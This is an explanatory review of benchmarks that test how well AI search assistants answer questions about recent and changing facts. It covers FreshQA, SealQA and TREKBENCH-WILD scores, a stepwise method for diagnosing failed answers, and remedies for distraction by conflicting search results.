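Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of cases, the search hadn't found enough relevant information. In another 32.7%, the assistant had answered from a source on the same subject that gave different details. Misreading the correct source accounted for only 3.3%.

They conclude that finding the right source is the main difficulty, and that models nearly always extract the right answer once they have it. This is probably true of simple questions about the news, although Hu and colleagues reached a different conclusion with harder questions. The model also writes the queries and chooses among the results, so a better search engine wouldn't prevent every failure to find the right source.

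Some of the errors may not be real mistakes. The reference answer is whatever the BBC article reported, so a model that gives a different figure from another reliable source is marked wrong. In another 9.2% of cases, the model found the right information but gave its answer in a form the software couldn't score. The classification is approximate, because the three models all agreed on the category for only 54.5% of the errors.

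### False premises in news questions

Suzgun and colleagues also changed a detail in some of the English questions so that they contained a false premise. One question was about Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government. It asked what percentage of the plan's policies the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article's figure of 53% came from a different organization. The questions had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which was the right choice here.

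Four models answered 100 of these questions each:

| Model | Correct | Noticed the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same models got 88–96% of the ordinary English questions right on those days. The drop is much too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 questions.

The two columns measure different abilities. Claude identified most of the false premises but often chose a wrong option anyway, while Grok often chose the right option without mentioning the false premise. The second column is closer to FreshQA's rule, which gives credit for pointing out the false assumption. By that rule, Gemini and Claude did fairly well and GPT-5 did badly. But a model got credit for identifying a false premise if it pointed it out anywhere in its reasoning, which a user might never see.

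The test is also harsher than most real mistakes would be. If a user names the wrong organization, replying "53%, but the figure comes from someone else" would be more useful than declining to answer, but the multiple-choice format doesn't allow it. The researchers treat the results as suggestive because the changes were deliberate and all the questions were in English.

### FreshQA questions in 2026

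The latest published scores on FreshQA questions come from TREKBENCH-WILD, a set of 144 questions that Hu and colleagues took from existing tests. It contains 49 FreshQA questions that are both fast-changing and multi-hop. Another 31 come from InfoDeepSeek, a test for agents that search in several steps, and 64 come from SealQA's hard questions. These are the percentages of correct answers with the models set to reason at length:

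| Model | FreshQA, no search | FreshQA, with search | All 144, no search | All 144, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 85.7 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9 | 79.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 75.5 | 34.0 | 64.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 | 75.5 | 25.0 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.2 | 73.5 | 35.4 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.9 | 71.4 | 16.7 | 40.3 |

The 49 FreshQA questions are too few to establish a ranking. GPT-5.4 got only three more right than Claude Opus 4.6 and five more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 30-answer gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on all 144 questions is much more reliable.

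Hu and colleagues tested Gemini using searches run by an OpenAI model, because they needed the search results for their analysis and Google's tool doesn't reveal them. Gemini's score with search therefore isn't a score for Google's product.

GPT-5.4 correctly answered a surprising 69.4% of fast-changing questions without search. The prompts asked for the answer as of a particular year, 2025 for 33 of the 49 questions and earlier for the others. GPT-5.4's training cutoff is August 31, 2025, so it could have learned many of the answers in training. Walters and colleagues tested models on facts that had changed after their cutoffs, and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna got just 23.3% of the plain questions right without search.

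The models' different starting points also make it hard to compare how much search helped them. One way to adjust for this is to work out what share of the possible improvement each model achieved. If c is the score without search and s the score with search, both as fractions, this is

(s − c)/(1 − c)

The result is 64% for Claude Opus 4.6, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude gained the most from search by this measure, although GPT-5.4 had the highest final score. These figures are rough too, since each is based on a net gain of only 8 to 18 answers.

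The reasoning setting mattered about as much as search. GPT-5.4 scored 65.3% on the FreshQA questions with search but without the high reasoning setting, slightly below the 69.4% it scored with the high setting and no search. Published scores are therefore hard to interpret when the reasoning setting isn't reported.

### What happens when the search tool changes

Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3.8-27B several different search tools:

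| Search tool | GPT-5.4, FreshQA | GPT-5.4, all 144 | Qwen, FreshQA | Qwen, all 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 48.6 | 44.9 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 63.3 | 36.1 | 65.3 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 67.3 | 41.0 | 71.4 | 40.3 |
| Anthropic's | 65.3 | 43.1 | 77.6 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's | 85.7 | 70.1 | 71.4 | 42.4 |

Across all the questions, GPT-5.4 scored 27 to 34 points higher with OpenAI's search tool than with any other. With the other tools, it got 8 to 18 fewer answers right than with no search.

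GPT-5.4 seems to have had trouble with unfamiliar search tools, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it with the company's own tool. The other tools didn't necessarily return bad results, since Qwen improved with every tool and scored highest with Anthropic's. When GPT-5.4 used Anthropic's tool, another model ran the search and passed on a list of results, which may have removed something useful. But its losses were larger with DuckDuckGo and Tavily, which didn't need this extra step.

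GPT-5.2 also did better with OpenAI's search than with Tavily in the *LIVENEWSBENCH* test, though by a smaller margin. A model and another company's search service may each score well separately but not together, so developers who plan to connect them should test the combination.

### Why the scores don't form a trend

Perplexity scored 66.2% on FreshQA in 2023 and 62.8% in 2024, both under relaxed scoring. Its score on valid questions rose from 68.9% to 72.6%, but its score on questions with false premises fell from 58.1% to 33.1%. Between the two evaluations, Perplexity changed its model, and Vu and colleagues updated the questions and replaced the human graders with FreshEval, so the effect of each change can't be determined from the two totals.

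Comparisons between different tests are even less reliable. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its own search, scored 40% on one set of news questions and 90.4% on another, with only a few months between the two sets. The first set required short free answers that combined several articles, while the second offered five options and needed only one article.

Suzgun and colleagues compare their results with RealTimeQA, where they say the best early systems scored around 60% and the leaders in 2024 scored in the low 80s. They acknowledge that the comparison is imprecise. RealTimeQA's questions came from weekly English-language quizzes and had four options, while theirs came from daily articles in six languages and had five. Assistants have very probably improved since 2022, but these numbers don't show by how much.

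To measure a trend, researchers would need to keep at least one system the same from test to test. Old commercial products are usually unavailable, but researchers can rerun an open model such as Mixtral. If it answered each new set of questions with the same prompt, a rise or fall in its score would suggest that the questions had become easier or harder. The search results would still differ, so researchers would ideally save them and give every system the same results in a second run.

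### Search companies' own scores

Companies that sell search services also publish FreshQA scores for them. These are hard to interpret without the score of the same model with search turned off. Zhang and colleagues ran a recent version of FreshQA without internet access and got these results, in percent:

| Model | All 600 questions | 154 fast-changing questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.3 | 46.8 |
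| GPT-5.2 | 72.2 | 47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8 | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 55.3 | 35.7 |

Suppose one company reports 85% using GPT-5.2 and another reports 80% using DeepSeek, but search added only about 13 points to the first score and about 25 to the second. The model would account for more of the first company's result than the search service would.

A company can also choose the version of FreshQA, the scoring rule and the model that grades the answers, and even an honest choice can change the result considerably. The scoring rule alone changed Perplexity's 2023 score by 14 points, and leaving out false-premise questions would have reduced Mixtral's 2024 lead over Perplexity from 11 points to less than one. The questions are also public, so a company may have adjusted its service while testing on them.

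An independent check should use the same model and instructions with every search service. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has an index that compares search services. It uses tasks other than FreshQA, so it can help show whether a service is good in general but can't confirm its FreshQA score.

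## Finding out why an answer failed, and which questions still fail

A score measures how often a system fails but doesn't show what to fix, because the same wrong answer can come from an expired reference answer, a poor query, a search engine that missed the right page, or a model that misread it. Hu and colleagues developed a series of tests, called TREKTRACE, to tell these causes apart. It requires the question, the reference answer, the web pages that support that answer, and a record of what the model searched for and found. It works without access to the model's inner workings, so it can also be used on commercial assistants that reveal their search results.

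### The diagnostic steps

1. Check the reference answer and the marking. The reference has to be right for the date the question asks about, and the reply has to be really wrong. If either check fails, the system isn't at fault and the diagnosis ends here.
2. Look for the gold evidence in the search results. Start by comparing web addresses. If they don't match, check whether other pages in the results contain the same facts. A page that merely covers the same subject doesn't count, but two pages that each supply half of the answer do.
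3. If the evidence is missing, read the queries. If they asked for the right person, date and fact, the search engine was at fault. Otherwise the query was.
4. Give the model the question again with only the gold evidence. If it still answers wrongly, it can't work out the answer from the right page. This is an interpretation failure.
5. If step 4 produced the right answer, run the model once more with its original search results, adding any gold evidence that the search missed. A wrong answer this time means that the other pages misled the model, which is a distraction failure.

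Steps 4 and 5 run even if the search failed, so one wrong answer can be assigned two causes. For example, the search may have missed the right page, and the model might have misread that page even if it had received it. If the search found the evidence and both reruns give the right answer, TREKTRACE classifies the error as random because it didn't recur.

People do step 1. GPT-5.4 does the checking in steps 2 and 3 and marks the reruns, while the model under test writes the new answers. A developer with a few dozen wrong answers could do all the checking by hand.

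Step 3 is the weakest because it depends on someone's opinion of the wording. A more direct check is to try a better query on the same search engine soon after the failure. If the new query finds the page, the original query was the problem.

Running steps 4 and 5 only once each can also give a misleading diagnosis. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, whatever pages it reads. One run of each step would give "interpretation" 50% of the time, "distraction" 25% and "random" 25%, so three times out of four the diagnosis would be something that made no difference. Five runs of each step would make this mistake much less likely.

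### Two wrong answers, step by step

Suppose a model answers the Grammy question from the section on dates by saying that Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea are tied for the most Album of the Year wins. The reviewer first checks whether anyone has matched Ghenea's total since his fifth win in February 2024. Nobody has, so the reference answer is still right and the model's answer is wrong.

The search results include a 2023 article about the tie, the 2024 report of Ghenea's fifth win and a 2026 page about Taylor Swift's record among artists. They contain the gold evidence, so step 3 isn't needed. The model answers Ghenea when given only the 2024 report, but answers with the tie again when given all three pages. The cause is therefore distraction, and another search wouldn't help. The model needs to compare the pages better, for example by noticing that the article about the tie is older than the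 fifth win.

If the 2024 report were missing from the search results, the diagnosis would change and would depend on the model's query. A query for the artist with the most wins would be at fault because it leaves out engineers. The search engine would be at fault if the model had searched for the person with the most wins, including engineers.

The second example is a real one from July 2022, when Kasai and colleagues asked GPT-3 which "head of state" had announced his resignation that week. It answered Andrew Cuomo instead of Boris Johnson. The question has a problem at step 1, because a British prime minister is head of government, not head of state, but the intended answer is clear enough to continue.

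None of the five articles was about Johnson. Two were about Cuomo. One was about the president of Ball State University and another was about the president of Oregon State University, apparently because they matched the words "state" and "resign". The query was at fault, because the software had sent the question to Google unchanged and "this week" doesn't specify a date. Kasai and colleagues didn't rerun the question with an article about Johnson, so it is unclear whether GPT-3 would have answered correctly if given one.

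### What went wrong for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Hu and colleagues applied TREKTRACE to the two models that scored highest on TREKBENCH-WILD, their set of 144 questions from FreshQA, InfoDeepSeek and SealQA. For GPT-5.4, 88.9% of the failures involved interpretation or distraction, and 27.8% involved the query or the search engine. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100.0% and 23.1%. Each model's percentages add up to more than 100% because some failures had both kinds of cause.

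The percentages and p-values together imply these numbers of failures:

| Where the fault was | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the query or the search engine | 2 | 0 |
| Only in the model's use of the evidence | 13 | 20 |
| Both | 3 | 6 |
| *Total* | 18 | 26 |

By these tests, supplying the missing pages would have fixed only 2 of the 44 failures. In most of the others, conflicting pages distracted the model, although interpretation failures became more common as the questions got harder.

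The choice of questions partly explains this. SealQA uses questions written to bring up misleading search results, and it supplied 64 of the 144 questions. Of the 43 GPT-5.4 answers that the automatic marking rejected, 29 were to SealQA questions, 7 to FreshQA questions and 7 to InfoDeepSeek questions. A test with more ordinary questions would probably show less distraction.

The sample is also only 18 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's 88.9% runs from about 67% to 97%. Hu and colleagues spent about $700 on all their experiments and couldn't afford a larger set. All the questions are in English.

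The two models gave 94 answers that were marked wrong, and the table leaves out 50 of them. Step 1 may have removed these 50 because the reference answer or the marking was wrong. If so, more than half of the apparent errors were not model errors, and GPT-5.4's 70.1% on these questions is probably too low. But Hu and colleagues also report checking TREKTRACE against people on "94 system-related error cases", which is hard to reconcile with this explanation because it would mean that step 1 removed none of the 94.

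Of the errors in the reference answers, 76% arose because the answer had changed, and another 10% because the source page no longer supported it. This is a good reason to do step 1 first, since the later steps compare everything with the reference answer.

Two PhD students checked TREKTRACE's verdicts and agreed with each other every time. Their agreement with TREKTRACE was 0.930 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

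κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which the two sides agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.930 is very high. However, the students reviewed verdicts TREKTRACE had already produced, which may have made them more likely to agree. In the few disagreements, TREKTRACE had attributed the failure to the search even though another page in the results contained the answer. It therefore slightly overcounts search failures, and correcting this would strengthen the main finding.

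### Why other studies blame the search

In 2022, failed searches caused about 72% of GPT-3's errors on the first six weeks of RealTimeQA questions. Kasai and colleagues read its free-form answers and judged 52% correct, 34% wrong because the search hadn't found the answer, and 13% wrong because GPT-3 had misread the articles.

We can estimate how much each fix would have raised accuracy with the formula from the section on the number of results, accuracy = c × r. The articles contained the answer for about 65% of the questions (c), and GPT-3 got 80% of those right (r). Perfect search would have raised accuracy from 52% to about 80%, while perfect reading would have raised it only to about 65%. This assumes GPT-3 would have read the missing articles as well as it read the others.

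The two studies tested very different systems. GPT-3 got one search of three news sites, with the question as the query, and saw only the opening of each article. GPT-5.4 could rewrite its queries, search again and open pages. Better searching removes the failures that are easiest to fix, so the rest are more likely to come from how the model reads what it finds.

The questions also differed. RealTimeQA's questions come from news quizzes and usually need one fact, while most TREKBENCH-WILD questions need several facts or a choice between conflicting claims.

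Kasai and colleagues also assigned only one cause to each wrong answer. If the right article was missing, they attributed the error to the search, even if GPT-3 would have misread the article. TREKTRACE would have recorded both causes in such cases.

Hu and colleagues cite a recent paper, *DoctorRAG* (2026), in which Jiao and co-authors still identified retrieval as the main bottleneck. By their account, the method records only the earliest faulty step, so a retrieval failure can hide a reading failure that would have followed.

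This difference in counting can't be the whole explanation. If TREKTRACE had recorded only the earliest fault, it would have attributed 5 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures and 6 of Gemini's 26 to the query or the search engine. Most of each model's failures would still come from how it used the evidence, so the systems and questions probably matter more than the counting rule.

In Suzgun and colleagues' news test, about a third of the errors occurred when an assistant answered from a page on the same subject with different details. Under TREKTRACE, these errors would count as distraction if the right page was also in the results, and as search failures if it wasn't.

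A developer therefore can't assume that the causes of failure found in one study apply to a different system. Better queries are the most promising thing to try for a simple program that searches once, but with a strong model that can search repeatedly, it makes more sense to improve how it compares the pages it finds.

### Questions with conflicting search results

SealQA has two sets of questions for testing live search. Seal-Hard contains 254 questions, and Seal-0 contains 111 of the hardest. Six researchers spent eight months writing them. To choose Seal-0, Pham and colleagues tried each question 10 to 15 times on several models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and kept only those that every model always got wrong.

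A typical difficulty is counting. One example in SealQA's marking instructions asks how many NBA players have scored at least 60 points in a regular-season game since 2024. An old article may give a total that was right when it came out, while another may count games instead of players. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Seal-0, no search | Seal-0, with search | Seal-Hard, no search | Seal-Hard, with search |
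|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 22.4 | 11.0 |
| o3 | – | 14.4 | – | 32.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3 | 41.4 | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-5 | 15.3 | 43.2 | 37.8 | 63.8 |

GPT-4.1's scores of zero on Seal-0 result from how the researchers selected the questions. The GPT-5 scores may be too high because the researchers tested those models after publishing SealQA, when a model with web search could have found the answers online.

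Newer models still get many of these questions wrong. On the 64 fast-changing Seal-Hard questions in TREKBENCH-WILD, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 54.7%. People find them hard too. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50, and the best scored 64.0%, compared with 28.0% for o3 on the same sample.

DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard fell by half when it received search results through FreshPrompt. Almost all of the loss was on older facts. Its score fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on never-changing questions but rose slightly, from 6.2% to 7.8%, on fast-changing ones. Misleading results seem to have replaced answers the model already knew. The size of the drop is uncertain, because another table in the paper shows a fall only from 19.3% to 15.4%.

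These questions are an extreme case for FreshPrompt, because their makers chose ones for which a word-for-word Google search works badly. A model trained to search still has an advantage, as GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% with ChatGPT's built-in search and 14.6% with FreshPrompt. Pham and colleagues also found that Self-Ask, which splits the question into simpler ones, generally did better than FreshPrompt, although both methods lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

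When this failure occurs, the reply usually gives one figure confidently and cites a real source for it, even though other search results give different figures. One remedy is to have the model list the competing answers, with the period and group each covers, before it chooses one.

### Whether more reasoning helps

Many models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. Pham and colleagues found that more reasoning gave no reliable benefit on Seal-0:

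| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| o3 | 11.7 | 17.1 | 14.4 |

They suggest that longer reasoning may make answers worse by giving misleading results more influence, but the scores are too close together to support this. Out of 111 questions, o4-mini fell from seven correct answers to five, and o3 got three fewer right at high effort than at medium.

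Later results suggest the opposite for most models. Hu and colleagues ran six commercial models with search on the 64 SealQA questions, both with and without the high reasoning setting:

| Model | Without the high setting | With the high setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 26.6 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.9 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23.4 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.9 | 35.9 |
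| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.9 | 32.8 |

GPT-5.4 doubled its score, and only Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, by two questions. Much of the difference between the studies may come from how much the models were reasoning to begin with. Across all 144 questions, GPT-5.4 produced about 100 tokens per question without the high setting, so it probably did very little reasoning, and about 3,100 with it. The models in the Seal-0 test were already reasoning even at low effort.

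The high setting also led to more searching. GPT-5.4 processed about four times as much text and Gemini 3.1 Pro about three times as much, so the gain may come partly from finding better pages. The high setting also costs more, with Gemini's bill for the 144 questions rising from about $22 to $71.

Asking a question several times can produce a correct answer that a single attempt misses. At medium effort, o4-mini answered 5.4% of Seal-0 questions correctly in one attempt, and 16.2% correctly in at least one of five attempts. This helps only if the software can identify the correct attempt, and a majority vote may select a wrong answer that comes up more often.

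### Questions that combine several new facts

Other questions have a clear answer, but no single page gives it. *LIVESEARCHBENCH* (2025) describes a way to write such questions automatically from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The software compares two copies of the database made a few months apart, picks out facts that are new or have changed, and writes questions at three levels of difficulty:

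- A single-fact question asks for one new fact, such as which country will host the ICLR 2026 conference.
- A combined question gives several conditions that only one answer meets, such as which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr.
- A vague question makes one of the conditions broader, such as "a Saudi Arabian club" instead of Al Nassr, and adds another condition so that there is still only one answer.

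The footballer is Cristiano Ronaldo. A model could answer this from its training data, so the example shows only the form of the question. The software accepts a question only if the database contains exactly one answer to it.

The researchers made one set of 300 questions from changes in late 2021 and another from changes between May and August 2025. They tested small open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. These are the scores of the largest, Qwen2.5-14B, in percent:

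| Method | Single fact, 2021 | Single fact, 2025 | Combined, 2021 | Combined, 2025 | Vague, 2021 | Vague, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 30.7 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 5.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 73.3 | 34.7 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 18.0 |
| Search-R1 | 73.3 | 29.3 | 61.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 18.0 |

Search-R1 trains a model to search in several steps by rewarding right answers. It did better than ordinary retrieval on combined questions but had no clear advantage on the others. With either method, accuracy on the 2025 questions was about 40% to 62% of what it was on the 2021 questions.

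The newer questions may be harder because the model couldn't have learned the answers in training and fewer web pages cover the facts. The two sets also contain different questions, and *LIVESEARCHBENCH* acknowledges that this may explain some of the gap. All the scores are lower than they should be because the marking accepts only exact matches.

Surprisingly, Search-R1 did worse on single new facts than on combined ones. The researchers think this is because single-fact questions tend to be about obscure people and things that have only just entered the database, while the extra conditions in a combined question help the search find the right one. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ordinary retrieval did better on single facts. Search-R1 may have learned habits that suit longer questions.

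Much stronger models can answer many questions that need several steps, but their accuracy depends heavily on the search tool. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 77.4% on the 31 InfoDeepSeek questions with OpenAI's search, 54.8% without search and 19.4% with Tavily. Qwen3-8B got none of them right with search.

A reader can often spot this failure because the answer meets only some of the conditions or answers only an intermediate step. It helps to have the model look up each fact separately and then check its answer against every condition. For new or obscure subjects, it should also search under other spellings and names.

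### Pages that almost answer the question

A newer page may meet every condition except one, like the page about Taylor Swift in the Grammy example. Hu and colleagues looked for these pages by searching for contrasts that are easy to miss, such as the company that distributed a film instead of the one that produced it, or a count instead of a percentage.

In their controlled tests, near misses did the most harm on difficult questions. With only outdated pages as distractors, GPT-5.4-mini got 38 of the 64 SealQA questions right. When near misses replaced some of the outdated pages, it got 30 right, and Qwen3.8-27B dropped from 39 to 33. On the FreshQA questions, GPT-5.4-mini got three fewer right and Qwen got one more.

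The resulting reply is often true but answers a slightly different question. The error is hard to catch because the cited page supports the reply. To notice it, a reader has to compare the page with the exact wording of the question.

There is only weak evidence that it helps to have the model write out the conditions and check each page against them. When models extracted an answer from every page and compared them, GPT-5.4-mini answered four more SealQA questions correctly and Qwen two more, but GLM-4.7-Flash did worse.

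### Events that are too recent

A search engine can't return an article that nobody has written yet or it hasn't indexed. For about 10% of RealTimeQA's questions, Google returned fewer than five articles, and Kasai and colleagues filled the gaps with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-3 therefore received four-year-old text for the questions with the fewest retrieved articles. Because the search covered only three news sites, the 10% doesn't directly measure how many events were too recent to have indexed articles.

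This is probably a smaller problem for major news today. Most of the assistants that Suzgun and colleagues tested did well on same-day news, but every question was about an event that a large broadcaster had already covered. A local election or a minor league match may take much longer to appear.

A typical sign is that all the results predate the event, such as previews of a match or reports about last year's winner. The model may then name the previous winner or conclude that the event hasn't happened. Finding no report of an event is weak evidence that it didn't take place, especially in the first few hours after it was due. A better reply would give the date of the latest report found and say there may be newer developments. The software can also repeat the search later or check an official site directly.

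### Facts that change by the minute

Kasai and colleagues open their paper by asking how many home runs the baseball player Shohei Ohtani has hit this season. The answer can change while someone is typing the question, and share prices change even faster.

The main test sets leave out most questions of this kind. FreshQA excludes answers that usually change more than once a week, SealQA excludes those that change too often, and the facts in TREKBENCH-WILD typically change over days or weeks. So these test sets don't measure how well assistants report a live score or a share price.

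A simple model shows why ordinary search is unsuitable. Suppose a fact changes at random times, on average once every T minutes, and never changes back. The chance that a page is still right after a minutes is

e^(−a/T)

If a fact changes every 10 minutes on average, a half-hour-old page has about a 5% chance of being right. If it changes once a month on average, a day-old page has about a 97% chance. Reading the page more accurately can't fix this, because the page is out of date.

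Hu and colleagues suggest using specialized tools for such facts. An assistant could get a share price from a market data service or a score from a live results service, and include the time of the figure in its reply. If it has only a web page, it should give the page's timestamp or say that it can't provide a current value. A precise figure given without a time may be out of date.

### When the search doesn't find the answer

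When the articles didn't contain the right answer, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated one, either from old articles in the prompt or, probably, from its training. It was repeating old articles when it named Cuomo and when it answered in June that the tax authority would start processing returns in January. When it named Venezuela as the country that had just declared itself bankrupt, the answer probably came from its training, since none of the five headlines mentions Venezuela. Without any articles, it had answered Greece to the same question.

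If the wrong answer appears in the search results, the model needs to compare the date of the page containing it with the period in the question. If it doesn't, the prompt should tell the model to answer only from the results and to report when they don't contain the answer, so that the software can search again.

Searching again can work even when the obvious query finds nothing useful. SealQA labels about 110 of its Seal-Hard questions as ones for which a Google search would return no correct answer. With ChatGPT's own search tool, o3 still got 30.0% of them right, compared with 34.7% of the questions expected to return a mix of right and wrong answers. Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results do more damage than conflicting ones, but o3's gap could easily be chance.
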